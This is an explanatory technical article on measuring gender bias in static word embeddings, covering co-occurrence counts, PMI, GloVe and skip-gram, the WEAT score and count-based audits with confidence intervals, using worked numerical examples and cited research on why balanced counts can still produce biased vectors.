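# Measuring bias in word embeddings beyond raw co-occurrence counts

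## Word vectors, co-occurrence counts and what a bias score is

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a list of numbers, called a vector. An algorithm learns these numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, using only which words appear near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces this idea to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in the same contexts. People also write about women and men in different contexts, and the vectors reflect those differences. Since 2016, researchers have used word embeddings to measure stereotypes in text. Their scores can be large even for an occupation that appears equally often near "she" and "he" in a corpus, so counting joint mentions alone can miss a bias.

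Word embeddings can be static or contextual. A static embedding, such as word2vec or GloVe, has one vector per word, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. A contextual model, such as BERT, computes a vector for each occurrence of a word based on the sentence. Most products that process language now use contextual models, including large language models.

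Static vectors are now used mainly in research on text and society, where having one vector per word is convenient. A historian can train one set of vectors per period and compare a word's position across them, though *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) warns that the method struggles with words of many senses. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, describes work of this sort on social class and on attitudes to being overweight, and *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) applies it to gender in Japan. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, list uses on clinical notes, legal opinions and court proceedings. According to *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), contextual vectors are now preferred for studying how words change meaning, but that study still trains word2vec alongside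 them and averages its contextual vectors to one per word. In 2026, a bias score from static vectors is therefore mostly a finding about a corpus and gives little direct evidence about any chatbot.

### From running text to a table of counts

Take a window of, say, four words on either side, and slide it along the text one word at a time. Whenever a neighbour falls inside the window, add one to the cell for that pair of words. The result is a co-occurrence table, with a row for each word and a column for each possible neighbour. These are a few of the cells that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

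| | pie | sugar | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

"Cherry" and "pie" have a first-order association because they appear near each other, and a single cell in the co-occurrence table records how often. "Cherry" and "strawberry" have a second-order association because they appear near the same other words, "pie" and "sugar". This would be true even if the two fruits never appeared in the same sentence, so detecting it requires comparing their whole rows in the table.

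The usual way to compare rows is the cosine. Multiply the two rows entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It divides by the vectors' lengths because frequent words have bigger counts everywhere and would otherwise look similar to everything. Over the four columns above, the cosine is 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry" and 0.02 for "cherry" and "information".

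Raw counts have another problem, which is that "the" and "and" co-occur with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) deals with this by comparing the count with what chance predicts:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Suppose a small corpus yields 10,000 pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Nurse" is the word in 100 of them and "she" is the neighbour in 200. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 pairs containing both. The corpus has 8, so the PMI is log₂(8/2) = 2. Now suppose "he" is the neighbour in 400 pairs, 8 of which also have "nurse" as the word. We would expect 4 such pairs by chance, so the PMI is log₂(8/4) = 1. "He" has a lower PMI with "nurse" than "she" does, despite the equal counts, because "he" is more common in this corpus.

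When a pair occurs less often than chance predicts, its PMI is negative, and a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, which is awkward to compute with. Positive PMI (PPMI) sets all negative values to zero. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg offered an intuition for why this loses so little: people easily connect "Canada" with "snow", but find it much harder to think of things Canada is unlike.

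### From counts to learned vectors

A full table is unwieldy because it needs a cell for every pair of words. The English Wikipedia vocabulary that Levy and Goldberg used had 189,533 words, so its table would have about 36 billion cells, most of them empty. Word2vec and GloVe replace each row with a few hundred numbers. This compression itself affects bias, but we first need to establish what the numbers approximate.

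Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from ratios. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam". For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio was close to 1. Ratios become differences once one takes logarithms, and differences are easy to represent with vectors. So GloVe gives every word i a vector wᵢ, gives every neighbour j a separate context vector uⱼ, and adjusts them all to make this sum as small as possible:

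J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here Xᵢⱼ is the co-occurrence count, and bᵢ and cⱼ are single numbers that account for how common each word is overall. If they end up close to the logarithms of the two words' total co-occurrence counts, the dot product is fitted to PMI plus a constant. The weight f is zero for pairs that never co-occur, rises with the count, and stops rising at a count of 100, so rare pairs have little influence on the fit and very common pairs don't dominate it.

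Skip-gram with negative sampling, the best-known word2vec method, learns word vectors without building a table of co-occurrence counts. It goes through the corpus and trains a classifier to tell real neighbours from random ones. In "a tablespoon of apricot jam", (apricot, jam) is a real pair. For each real pair, the algorithm also draws k random words as false neighbours, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix" for "apricot". Training then nudges the vector for "apricot" towards the context vector for "jam" and away from those for "Tolstoy" and "matrix".

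This looks like a different procedure from GloVe's, and Levy and Goldberg showed that it has nearly the same target. Write x for the dot product of one word vector with one context vector. Each time the pair occurs in the text, training pushes x up. Each time the context word comes up as a random draw, training pushes x down, and the expected number of such draws is k times the number of joint occurrences that chance predicts. The two pressures balance where eˣ equals the observed count divided by k times the chance count. Taking natural logarithms gives

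w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So skip-gram approximately factorises a PMI table with every cell shifted down by the same amount, which means it finds two smaller tables whose product is close to that shifted table. In the "nurse" and "she" example, with k = 1, the best dot product is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its own best value. Vectors used in practice are too short for that, so training favours fitting the frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg found that, with k = 1, the training objective was 31.4% off its best possible value for skip-gram vectors of 100 numbers and 7.4% off for vectors of 1,000.

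The product of a word vector with a *context* vector tracks PMI. Bias audits usually compare two word vectors instead, such as those for "nurse" and "she". This measures second-order association, because two word vectors are close when they have similar products with the whole range of context vectors. Some practitioners add each word's context vector to its word vector, which mixes some first-order association back in.

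### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most widely used bias score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant". WEAT uses the cosine between word vectors in place of reaction time.

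It needs four word lists. X and Y hold the target words, such as the names of flowers and of insects, while A and B hold the attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each target word w, take its average cosine with A and subtract its average cosine with B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over a in A − mean cos(w, b) over b in B

Then compare the two target sets, and divide by the spread of s across all the target words together:

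d = [ mean s(x, A, B) over x in X − mean s(y, A, B) over y in Y ] / std s(w, A, B) over X and Y

This d is the effect size. Either pair of lists can hold the seed words, the ones that stand for the social groups.

This example uses invented cosines to show the arithmetic. The target words are "engineer" and "mechanic" in set X and "nurse" and "librarian" in set Y, and one seed word represents each group.

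| | cosine with "he" | cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| mechanic | 0.26 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| nurse | 0.22 | 0.34 | −0.12 |
| librarian | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

The averages are +0.08 for X and −0.08 for Y, a gap of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.099, so d is about 1.6. This is the sample standard deviation, which *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) specifies. It divides by one less than the number of words. The other common version divides by the number of words and would give 1.9. The choice hardly matters for lists of realistic length.

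The effect size d measures how cleanly the two sets separate relative to their own spread, and its maximum is 2. Dividing every s in the table by ten would leave d unchanged, so a d of 1.6 doesn't mean that the differences in s are large, even though psychology conventionally treats 0.8 as a large effect.

To test significance, WEAT shuffles the target words between X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the shuffled gap is larger than the real one. Four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways. The real split has the largest gap of the six, but chance alone would produce that result one time in six, which is too often to count as evidence of bias. Caliskan and colleagues used between 6 and 32 words per target set.

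### What "bias" means, and the first findings

Bias here means a difference in association between groups. "Nurse" lies close to "woman", but it also lies fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to people. It shows bias only if it is closer to one than to the other.

Some such differences reflect the meaning of the word. "Actress" lies nearer to "she" than to "he", as it should in a good embedding. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) therefore separated words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", from words that ought to be neutral, and looked for bias only in the second group.

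A difference does not show harm either. Caliskan and colleagues distinguished three terms: "bias" for any prior information, "stereotyped" for biases that come from parts of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and "prejudiced" for actions based on those biases. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft of their paper, said more bluntly that prejudice can be identified only by its bad consequences. Calculations on vectors cannot find those consequences. Bolukbasi and colleagues described a hypothetical harm, in which a search engine ranks John's page above Mary's in a search for computer science students when the pages differ only in the name.

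Their experiments used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The occupations nearest "she" included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest "he" included maestro, skipper and philosopher. The team also used the embedding to generate 150 analogies and asked ten US crowd workers to judge each one. At least half of the workers judged 29 of the analogies to be gender stereotypes, such as "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon", and 72 to be appropriate, such as "she is to queen as he is to king". An occupation's position between "she" and "he" correlated moderately, at 0.51, with how stereotyped the workers thought the job was. These positions correlated much more strongly, at 0.81, with those in a GloVe embedding of web text, so the pattern was not specific to one newspaper corpus or one algorithm.

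Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe vectors that GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, which left them less freedom to choose words that would produce the expected results. All ten tests gave results in the same direction as the human studies. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50), and European American names more than African American names (1.41). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81). These effect sizes can't be compared with those from the human studies, because the subjects in WEAT are words, not people. The ten tests are still the standard set, although Ono and colleagues found in 2026 that correcting the geometry of the vectors changed whether a result was significant in over 30% of cases.

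Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women in 2015. Much of the "bias" the score measures is therefore a fairly accurate reflection of who does which job.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an example of how direct co-occurrence counts can mislead. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual and leave the expected unsaid, so direct counts would make "nurse" look more male than "quarterback". In the embedding, "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male". They attributed this to second-order association, though they offered it as an illustration and did not test it. Caliskan and colleagues likewise reported that raw co-occurrence probabilities gave much weaker results than embeddings in pilot work, but that work concerned free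 associations (the words people volunteer when given a prompt word), not social groups.

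## Auditing a corpus by counting

A count-based audit compares how often a word such as "nurse" appears near words for women with how often it appears near words for men. It needs no embedding. Researchers now also run such audits on text used to train large language models. *Rewriting History* (2025) used regular expressions (search patterns for text) to find professions and pronouns that occur together. *How far can bias go?* (2024) looked for gender gaps across occupations in Dolma, a corpus used to train the OLMo language models.

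A careful audit goes like this:

1. Choose the seed words for each group, the target words to test, and the size of the window.
2. Count how often each target word falls inside the window around a seed word, separately for each group.
3. Correct for how common each group's seed words are.
4. Put an interval around the result, to show how far chance could have moved it.
5. Report the score together with the word lists, the window, the raw counts and the number of words tested.

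The first step, choosing the word lists, deserves more care than it usually gets. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, gathered 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. One set meant to stand for women included "baker", "nanny" and "socialite", so an audit that used it would count "nanny" as female whatever the corpus contained. A set for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which also builds in a link between women and domestic work. Antoniak and Mimno also measured how close several female seed sets lay to a group of unpleasant words, in vectors trained on reviews of history and biography books, and the results varied widely from set to set. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from scratch and found similar variation. Both teams worked with cosines, but a count depends on its word lists just as much.

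Some seed words have meanings unrelated to gender. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) counted gendered words in the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, about 2.1 million instruction-response pairs. Their lists included "miss", which is often a verb, and "pop", which often refers to music, so they treat their totals as an upper bound on gendered usage.

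### Equal counts are not equal rates

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, give the frequencies of common seed words in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. "He" is more than three times as common as "she". Suppose that some occupation turns up 1,000 times near each:

| | she | he |
|---|---|---|
| occurrences in the corpus | 3,517,570 | 11,815,189 |
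| joint mentions with the occupation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| occurrences per joint mention | 3,518 | 11,815 |

The counts are equal, but the occupation is about 3.36 times as likely to appear near a given "she" as near a given "he" (the natural logarithm of this ratio is 1.21). The occupation would need about 3,359 mentions near "he" for the rates to be equal. Correcting for how often each pronoun occurs can also reverse a result. An occupation with 1,000 mentions near "she" and 2,000 near "he" seems male-associated from the raw counts, but it is 1.68 times as likely to appear near a given "she" as near a given "he".

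The right number depends on what the auditor wants to know. Raw counts show what a reader of the corpus will encounter, which is "he" beside this second occupation twice as often as "she". Rates are better for finding out how the text describes women compared with men. Valentini and colleagues regard the shortage of "she" as a bias in its own right, which anyone can measure by counting pronouns, and argue that a score for stereotyped contexts shouldn't depend on it. Reporting both raw counts and rates seems sensible.

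The size of the correction depends on the seed words. In the same Wikipedia, "girl" is slightly more common than "boy" (141,616 against 124,326), so a word that co-occurs equally often with both leans slightly towards "boy". Pooled together, the eight male words that Valentini and colleagues used occur 24.8 million times and the eight female words 8.4 million times, a ratio of 2.96. But "he", "his" and "him" make up 94% of the male total, so a pooled score mostly reflects pronouns. WEAT instead averages over seed words, which gives "hers" (5,706 occurrences) the same weight as "her" (3.7 million).

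The effect of correcting for base rates also depends on the corpus. Gadhia and colleagues found 7.7% more female words than male ones in the OLMo 3 fine-tuning data, so the correction would change little there. Even so, a classifier labeled the person as male in most of the data's mentions of occupations.

### The score and its interval

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, turned this comparison into a bias score. It is the difference between a target word's PMI with group A's seed words and its PMI with group B's:

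score(x) = PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

P(x | A) is the share of the neighbours of group A's seed words that are x. The overall frequency of x appears in both PMI terms and cancels out. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means x is twice as likely near one group's seed words as near the other's, and a score of 0 means it is equally likely near both. In the small invented corpus of the previous section, "nurse" was 8 of the 200 neighbours of "she" (4%) and 8 of the 400 neighbours of "he" (2%), so it scored 0.69. In the 2014 English Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32 with the pooled lists, meaning it was 3.73 times as likely near a female seed word as near a male one.

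To get an interval, write a and b for the joint mentions of x with each group, and a′ and b′ for all the other neighbours of each group's seed words. The odds ratio is (a/a′) / (b/b′). Because a and b are normally tiny beside a′ and b′, its logarithm is almost the same as the score. Even in the invented corpus, where "nurse" is an unusually large share of the neighbours, it is 0.71 against 0.69. This helps because the log odds ratio has a well-known standard error:

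SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/a′ + 1/b′) ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This is how it looks for an occupation with equal counts near "she" and "he" in the 2021 Wikipedia:

| joint mentions with each | score | 95% interval | times as likely near "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 1.12 to 1.30 | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.34 to 2.09 | 1.4 to 8.1 |
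| 5 | 1.21 | −0.03 to 2.45 | 0.97 to 11.6 |

With five mentions each, the interval includes zero, so the audit can't rule out equal rates. The same is true of "nurse" in the invented corpus, where eight mentions each give an interval from about −0.29 to 1.67, so the difference in PMI could easily be due to chance.

An audit of many words must also correct for the number of tests. At the 95% level, about one unbiased word in twenty will look biased, or roughly two in a list of 44 occupations. Valentini and colleagues therefore adjusted their p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the words an audit flags.

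These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats every joint mention as an independent event, but mentions cluster in real text, and one long article about a nursing school can supply dozens of them. Suppose the 1,000 mentions near each pronoun came in batches of ten, each batch from a single article. They would carry about as much information as 100 independent mentions, and the interval would widen to 0.93 to 1.49. *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) addresses this clustering in a related problem, testing whether a word is more frequent in one corpus than in another. Its test needs no assumption about how words cluster in documents, and it also works for log ratios. An auditor can also resample whole documents, recount and see how much the score changes. With counts, this takes little compute because there is no model to retrain.

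### How counts compare with embedding scores

Valentini and colleagues tested whether the count-based score picks up the same patterns as embeddings in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2023), the published version of the 2021 paper. They computed both kinds of score on Wikipedia from 2014 (1.2 billion words) and on film and television subtitles (2.4 billion), using a window of ten words and ignoring words that occurred fewer than 100 times. They then correlated the scores with outside data. For 50 names shared by women and men, they used the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 US census. For about 4,600 ordinary words, they used ratings of how feminine or masculine each word is, given by people at the University of Glasgow.

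| | counts | GloVe | skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| names, Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| names, subtitles | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| ratings, Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| ratings, subtitles | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

No method was consistently best. Results for occupations were similar, except that skip-gram did clearly better than counts on the subtitles (0.79 against 0.66). Embeddings also did better than counts on the Glasgow ratings once the team gave less weight to words with noisy scores. With this weighting, skip-gram reached 0.66 on Wikipedia and counts reached 0.44. That comparison is not quite fair, because the noise estimates, and therefore the word weights, differed between methods.

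Two methods can have similar correlations over a whole word list and still disagree on a single word. In the subtitles, "evil" had a male score by counting and a female score by skip-gram. An auditor can easily check the counting result by reading every line in which "evil" appears near "he" or "she". The skip-gram result also reflects the neighbours that "evil" shares with those words, and Valentini and colleagues could not say exactly where it came from. Being able to trace a score to its source is a strong reason to use counting in an audit that someone may have to defend.

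Counting is also quick. It took about 20 minutes on a four-core desktop computer. Skip-gram took about an hour for each pass through the corpus, and GloVe took more than eight hours, at five minutes for each of 100 iterations.

The significance tests differed much more than the correlations did. For the names on Wikipedia, most count-based scores were significantly different from zero, but with skip-gram only one name's score was, even at the 10% level. The results differ because the two tests measure different kinds of uncertainty. The usual test for a single word's embedding score shuffles the seed words between the groups, so it checks whether the result depends on which seed words the researcher picked. It doesn't account for how much text each vector is based on, and it can't be run with only one seed word per group. The count-based interval reflects the amount of text but treats the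 seed words as fixed, so it can be narrow even when they are badly chosen.

Since 2024, embeddings have also had an interval of this second kind. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) introduced GloVe-V, which holds GloVe's context vectors fixed. Each word's own vector is the solution of a weighted regression on that word's co-occurrence counts, and GloVe-V estimates the vector's uncertainty from the residuals. Rare words get wide intervals. In a corpus of twentieth-century American English, the WEAT score linking men with careers and women with family was significantly larger than the one for mathematics and the arts, but not significantly larger than the one for science and the arts. The method works only for words that have more distinct neighbours than the vector has dimensions. In a fairly small *New York Times* corpus, it covered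 36% of the words when vectors had 300 dimensions and 96% when they had 50. Testability therefore no longer sets counting apart as it did in 2021, though counting still takes less computation and is easier to explain.

The count-based score also has a small flaw. In the 2022 experiments, it leaned slightly male for words of every frequency, even after the team shuffled all the words in the corpus.

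### What counting misses

Co-occurrence counts often link a pronoun to a word it doesn't refer to. In "The surgeon thanked the nurse before she began to operate," most readers take "she" to be the surgeon, but the counts for "surgeon" and "nurse" both go up by one. Counts also often miss real links. "The nurse came in. She was late" adds nothing if the window stops at the end of a sentence, as it did in the experiments of Valentini and colleagues. Gadhia and colleagues instead used classifiers that read the passage. They rejected pronoun counting for identifying the gender of the main character in stories written by OLMo 3, because 15.9% of their test stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. Their classifier recovered the stated gender in 90.5% of the test stories, so it is useful but introduces its own errors.

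A text can also reveal someone's group without using a seed word, as in "The engineer is on maternity leave" or "Lakisha repaired the engine". Adding names to the seed list helps only if the names separate the groups. Among the sets that Antoniak and Mimno collected, a list of Black surnames and a list of white surnames both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Researchers often drop rare surnames for lack of data, which can also skew results. Vallebueno and colleagues found that using only the most frequent Asian surnames exaggerated an embedding score for anti-Asian bias. They suspect this is because those names tend to belong to historical figures such as Mao.

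Counting a target word misses its synonyms. A search for "nurse" will not find "She has been an RN for ten years", even though the sentence is about a nurse. Embeddings reduce this problem because "RN" and "nurse" get similar vectors. Valentini and colleagues report that "nurture" had a significant gender score on Wikipedia, but its rarer synonym "nourish" did not. The result for "nourish" alone could mean either that there was no bias or that there was too little data. They advise including every relevant synonym and form of a word.

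Longer lists can't help when the whole subject is rare. If "She trained as a perfusionist" were the only sentence in the 2021 Wikipedia with that job near either pronoun, the count for "he" would be zero and the score would be infinite. To avoid this, Valentini and colleagues add a small number to every count, 0.5 in their experiments, which would give "perfusionist" a score of 2.31 with an interval from −0.89 to 5.51. A job that never appears near either pronoun would get 0.5 mentions with each and, because "she" is rarer than "he", a score of 1.21. The job with 1,000 mentions with each pronoun has the same score, and only the interval for the unmentioned job (−2.7 to 5.1) shows that its score has no evidence behind it.

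More text would shrink that interval, and a better classifier would sort out more of the pronouns, but neither would help joint counts capture associations between words that share contexts without appearing together. Suppose a corpus contains "She was gentle with the patients" and "The nurse was gentle with the patients", but never has "she" near "nurse". The joint count is zero, however many such sentences there are. An embedding will still tend to place the two words close together because they appear in similar contexts, which is called second-order association.

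## Why balanced counts still produce biased vectors

In the "gentle" example, "nurse" never appears near "she". A word that appears near both pronouns at equal rates can have a similar bias. A count-based audit scores such a word zero, yet its vector may lie much closer to "she" than to "he".

### Shared contexts

Here are some invented PPMI values for three words over six contexts. For now, each word's row is its vector, with no compression.

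| | he | she | ward | gentle | engine | wrench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| she | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| he | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

"Nurse" has a PPMI of 1 with both pronouns, so it turns up near each of them twice as often as chance predicts. The rates are equal. Comparing whole rows gives a different picture:

nurse · she = 1 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 9

nurse · he = 1 + 1 = 2

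The row for "nurse" has length √15 and the rows for "she" and "he" both have length √7, so the cosines are 9/√105 = 0.88 with "she" and 2/√105 = 0.20 with "he". The pronoun columns add 2 to each dot product, so the gap between them comes entirely from "ward" and "gentle", which appear near both "nurse" and "she". Without the pronoun columns, the cosines would be even further apart, at 0.87 and 0.

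A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of context words, and only a few are pronouns. In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) split similarity scores into the contributions of individual context words, using vectors trained on the English Wikipedia. "Midwife", "matron" and "nursing" were among the contexts that pulled "nurse" most strongly towards the female side, and "enlisted", "surgeon" and "sergeant" were among those that pulled it towards the male side.

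They regard these contributions as a flaw in the score, because "midwife" is the name of a job and "nurse" may share contexts with it for purely medical reasons. They recommend measuring direct co-occurrence instead, which makes sense if the question is which words writers put next to words for women. But anyone who plans to use the vectors, say in a search engine, also needs to know about the shared contexts, because those contexts will affect the results.

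Word vectors can capture much of how two words are related even if the words never appear in the same sentence. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) deleted all 108,898 sentences in a large web corpus that contained both words of a male–female pair, such as "son" and "daughter". They trained 300-dimensional word2vec vectors on the remaining text and tested them on analogies such as "son is to daughter as father is to mother". Accuracy fell only from 48.0% to 42.8%, and it was still 38.6% when they deleted every sentence containing any two words from their list of pairs. Most of what these vectors captured about gender pairs therefore didn't depend on direct co-occurrence, but the experiment didn't test occupations, so it doesn't show how far "nurse" would lean toward one gender.

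The "nurse" example is consistent with a theorem in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019), because it doesn't meet one of the theorem's assumptions. The paper proved that if a word has the same PMI with "he" and "she", then its vector has the same dot product with the vectors for both. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, and that each word's context vector is its word vector multiplied by a constant. The rows above meet the first assumption, since they are the table, but not the second. Trained vectors don't meet the first, because they have too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly.

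### Compression

When an embedding has too few numbers to reproduce every cell, words with similar rows end up sharing a compromise. The extreme case is an embedding with a single number per word. Take these invented values:

| | she | he | ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| midwife | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| nurse | 2 | 2 | 4 |

"Nurse" is balanced and "midwife" is not. The best approximation, meaning the one with the smallest total squared error, assigns 0.763 to "midwife" and 0.646 to "nurse", and assigns 4.34, 1.29 and 5.64 to the three contexts. Multiplying each word's number by each context's number gives back an approximate table:

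| | she | he | ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| midwife | 3.32 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| nurse | 2.81 | 0.84 | 3.64 |

"Nurse" now has a value for "she" more than three times its value for "he". This is unavoidable because with one number per word, all the rows have to be proportional to each other. The approximation is good by the usual standard, with an error of only 6.6% of the table's total squared size. So an embedding can fit a table well overall and still get the balance of a particular word quite wrong.

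A second number per word would reproduce this small table perfectly. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, so the effect should be much weaker, though they also have far more columns to fit.

Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, looked at a related effect in vectors of 300 numbers. They generated artificial words that had no neighbours in common, but whose neighbours were themselves used alike. It is as if "nurse" only ever appeared near "ward" and "midwife" only near "clinic", while "ward" and "clinic" appeared in the same contexts. (They call this second-order co-occurrence, but it is one step further removed than second-order association as defined here.) They then measured the average cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine:

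| | neighbours used alike | no overlap at all |
|---|---|---|
| PPMI rows, uncompressed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| compressed PPMI rows | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| skip-gram | 0.0 | 0.79 |

The words appeared unrelated in the uncompressed rows but practically identical in both kinds of compressed vector. So 300 numbers per word are not enough to eliminate this blurring. But the neighbours' contexts overlapped completely in the artificial data. The contexts of real words overlap only partially, so the effect on them should be smaller.

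A model by Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, helps explain why direct co-occurrence matters so little. It treats each word as a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or male, and royal or not royal. In the simplest version, sharing attribute k multiplies the rate at which two words co-occur by 1 + sₖ, and differing on it multiplies the rate by 1 − sₖ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the attributes:

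PMI(i, j) = Σ log(1 ± sₖ)

A table built like this has one strong pattern for each attribute, and compression keeps the strongest patterns first. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells. Removing the co-occurrence of every pair of words that differ only in gender changes 256 of those cells. This change has a size of around 16, while the attribute patterns have sizes of around 256, so compression still keeps the gender pattern. Korchinski and colleagues made the equivalent change to a Wikipedia table for 10,000 words, and analogy accuracy barely fell.

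Balancing "nurse" between "he" and "she" alters even fewer cells. By the same reasoning, it should leave the gender pattern in the table intact, and the compressed vector for "nurse" should mostly follow the rest of its row. Under the model, this should stop as the number of dimensions grows, because the embedding starts to reproduce the altered cells too. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also found that the geometry of a group of words withstands large changes to their co-occurrence statistics, even at intermediate dimensions. It explained this as a collective effect of many words.

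Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much the tilt of real words changes between a corpus and its vectors. They trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and found how far each word lay along the direction that separates words such as "woman" and "man", averaged over ten pairs. They then calculated from the co-occurrence statistics where the word would have been if the vectors had reproduced the PMI table exactly. These are the average sizes of the tilt, ignoring its direction:

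| | expected from corpus | in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 other words, chosen at random | 0.125 | 0.119 |

"Nurse" increased more than fivefold, from 0.190 female to 1.047 female. "Architect" switched from 0.063 female to 0.162 male. But "doctor" fell from 0.135 female to 0.059 female. The expected values depend on constants that the team had to estimate, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, a wrong constant would have rescaled every word, and the randomly chosen words stayed about the same on average.

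Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the growth to second-order similarity, which can have a larger effect when the vectors can't reproduce the table exactly. Compression alone seems unlikely to account for all of it. In the "midwife" example, compression mostly moves the tilt from one word to another. The gap between "she" and "he" grows from 0 to 1.97 for "nurse" but shrinks from 4 to 2.33 for "midwife". Shared contexts probably account for much of the rest. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary the number of dimensions and measure what changes for words with balanced counts.

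### Sentences that carry two stereotypes

Gender can affect the similarity between two words even when neither refers to a gender, as "she" and "he" do. In the Google News vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They removed the gender direction from the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball", measured how much similarity was left, and estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the original similarity. For "pitcher" and "softball" the figure was −1%, as expected, since softball teams have pitchers.

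*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) calls such a link an indirect stereotype and gives the example of "handsome" and "engineer". Writers use both words mainly for men, so "He is a handsome engineer" is more common than the same sentence with "she" or with "sentimental". "Handsome" and "engineer" therefore appear together more often than "sentimental" and "engineer", even if nobody believes engineers are especially good-looking.

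To put numbers on this, George and colleagues suppose that "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and that writers call a male engineer handsome three times as often as a female one. Take 600 mentions of engineers, 400 of them men and 200 women, and say that writers call 3% of the men and 1% of the women handsome. That makes 12 + 2 = 14 handsome engineers. If the 600 had been half men and half women, there would have been 9 + 3 = 12. In general, if p is the rate for women, the adjustment is

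(½ · 3p + ½ · p) / (⅔ · 3p + ⅓ · p) = 2p / (7p/3) = 6/7

So a seventh of the co-occurrence between "handsome" and "engineer" is there only because most of the engineers are men.

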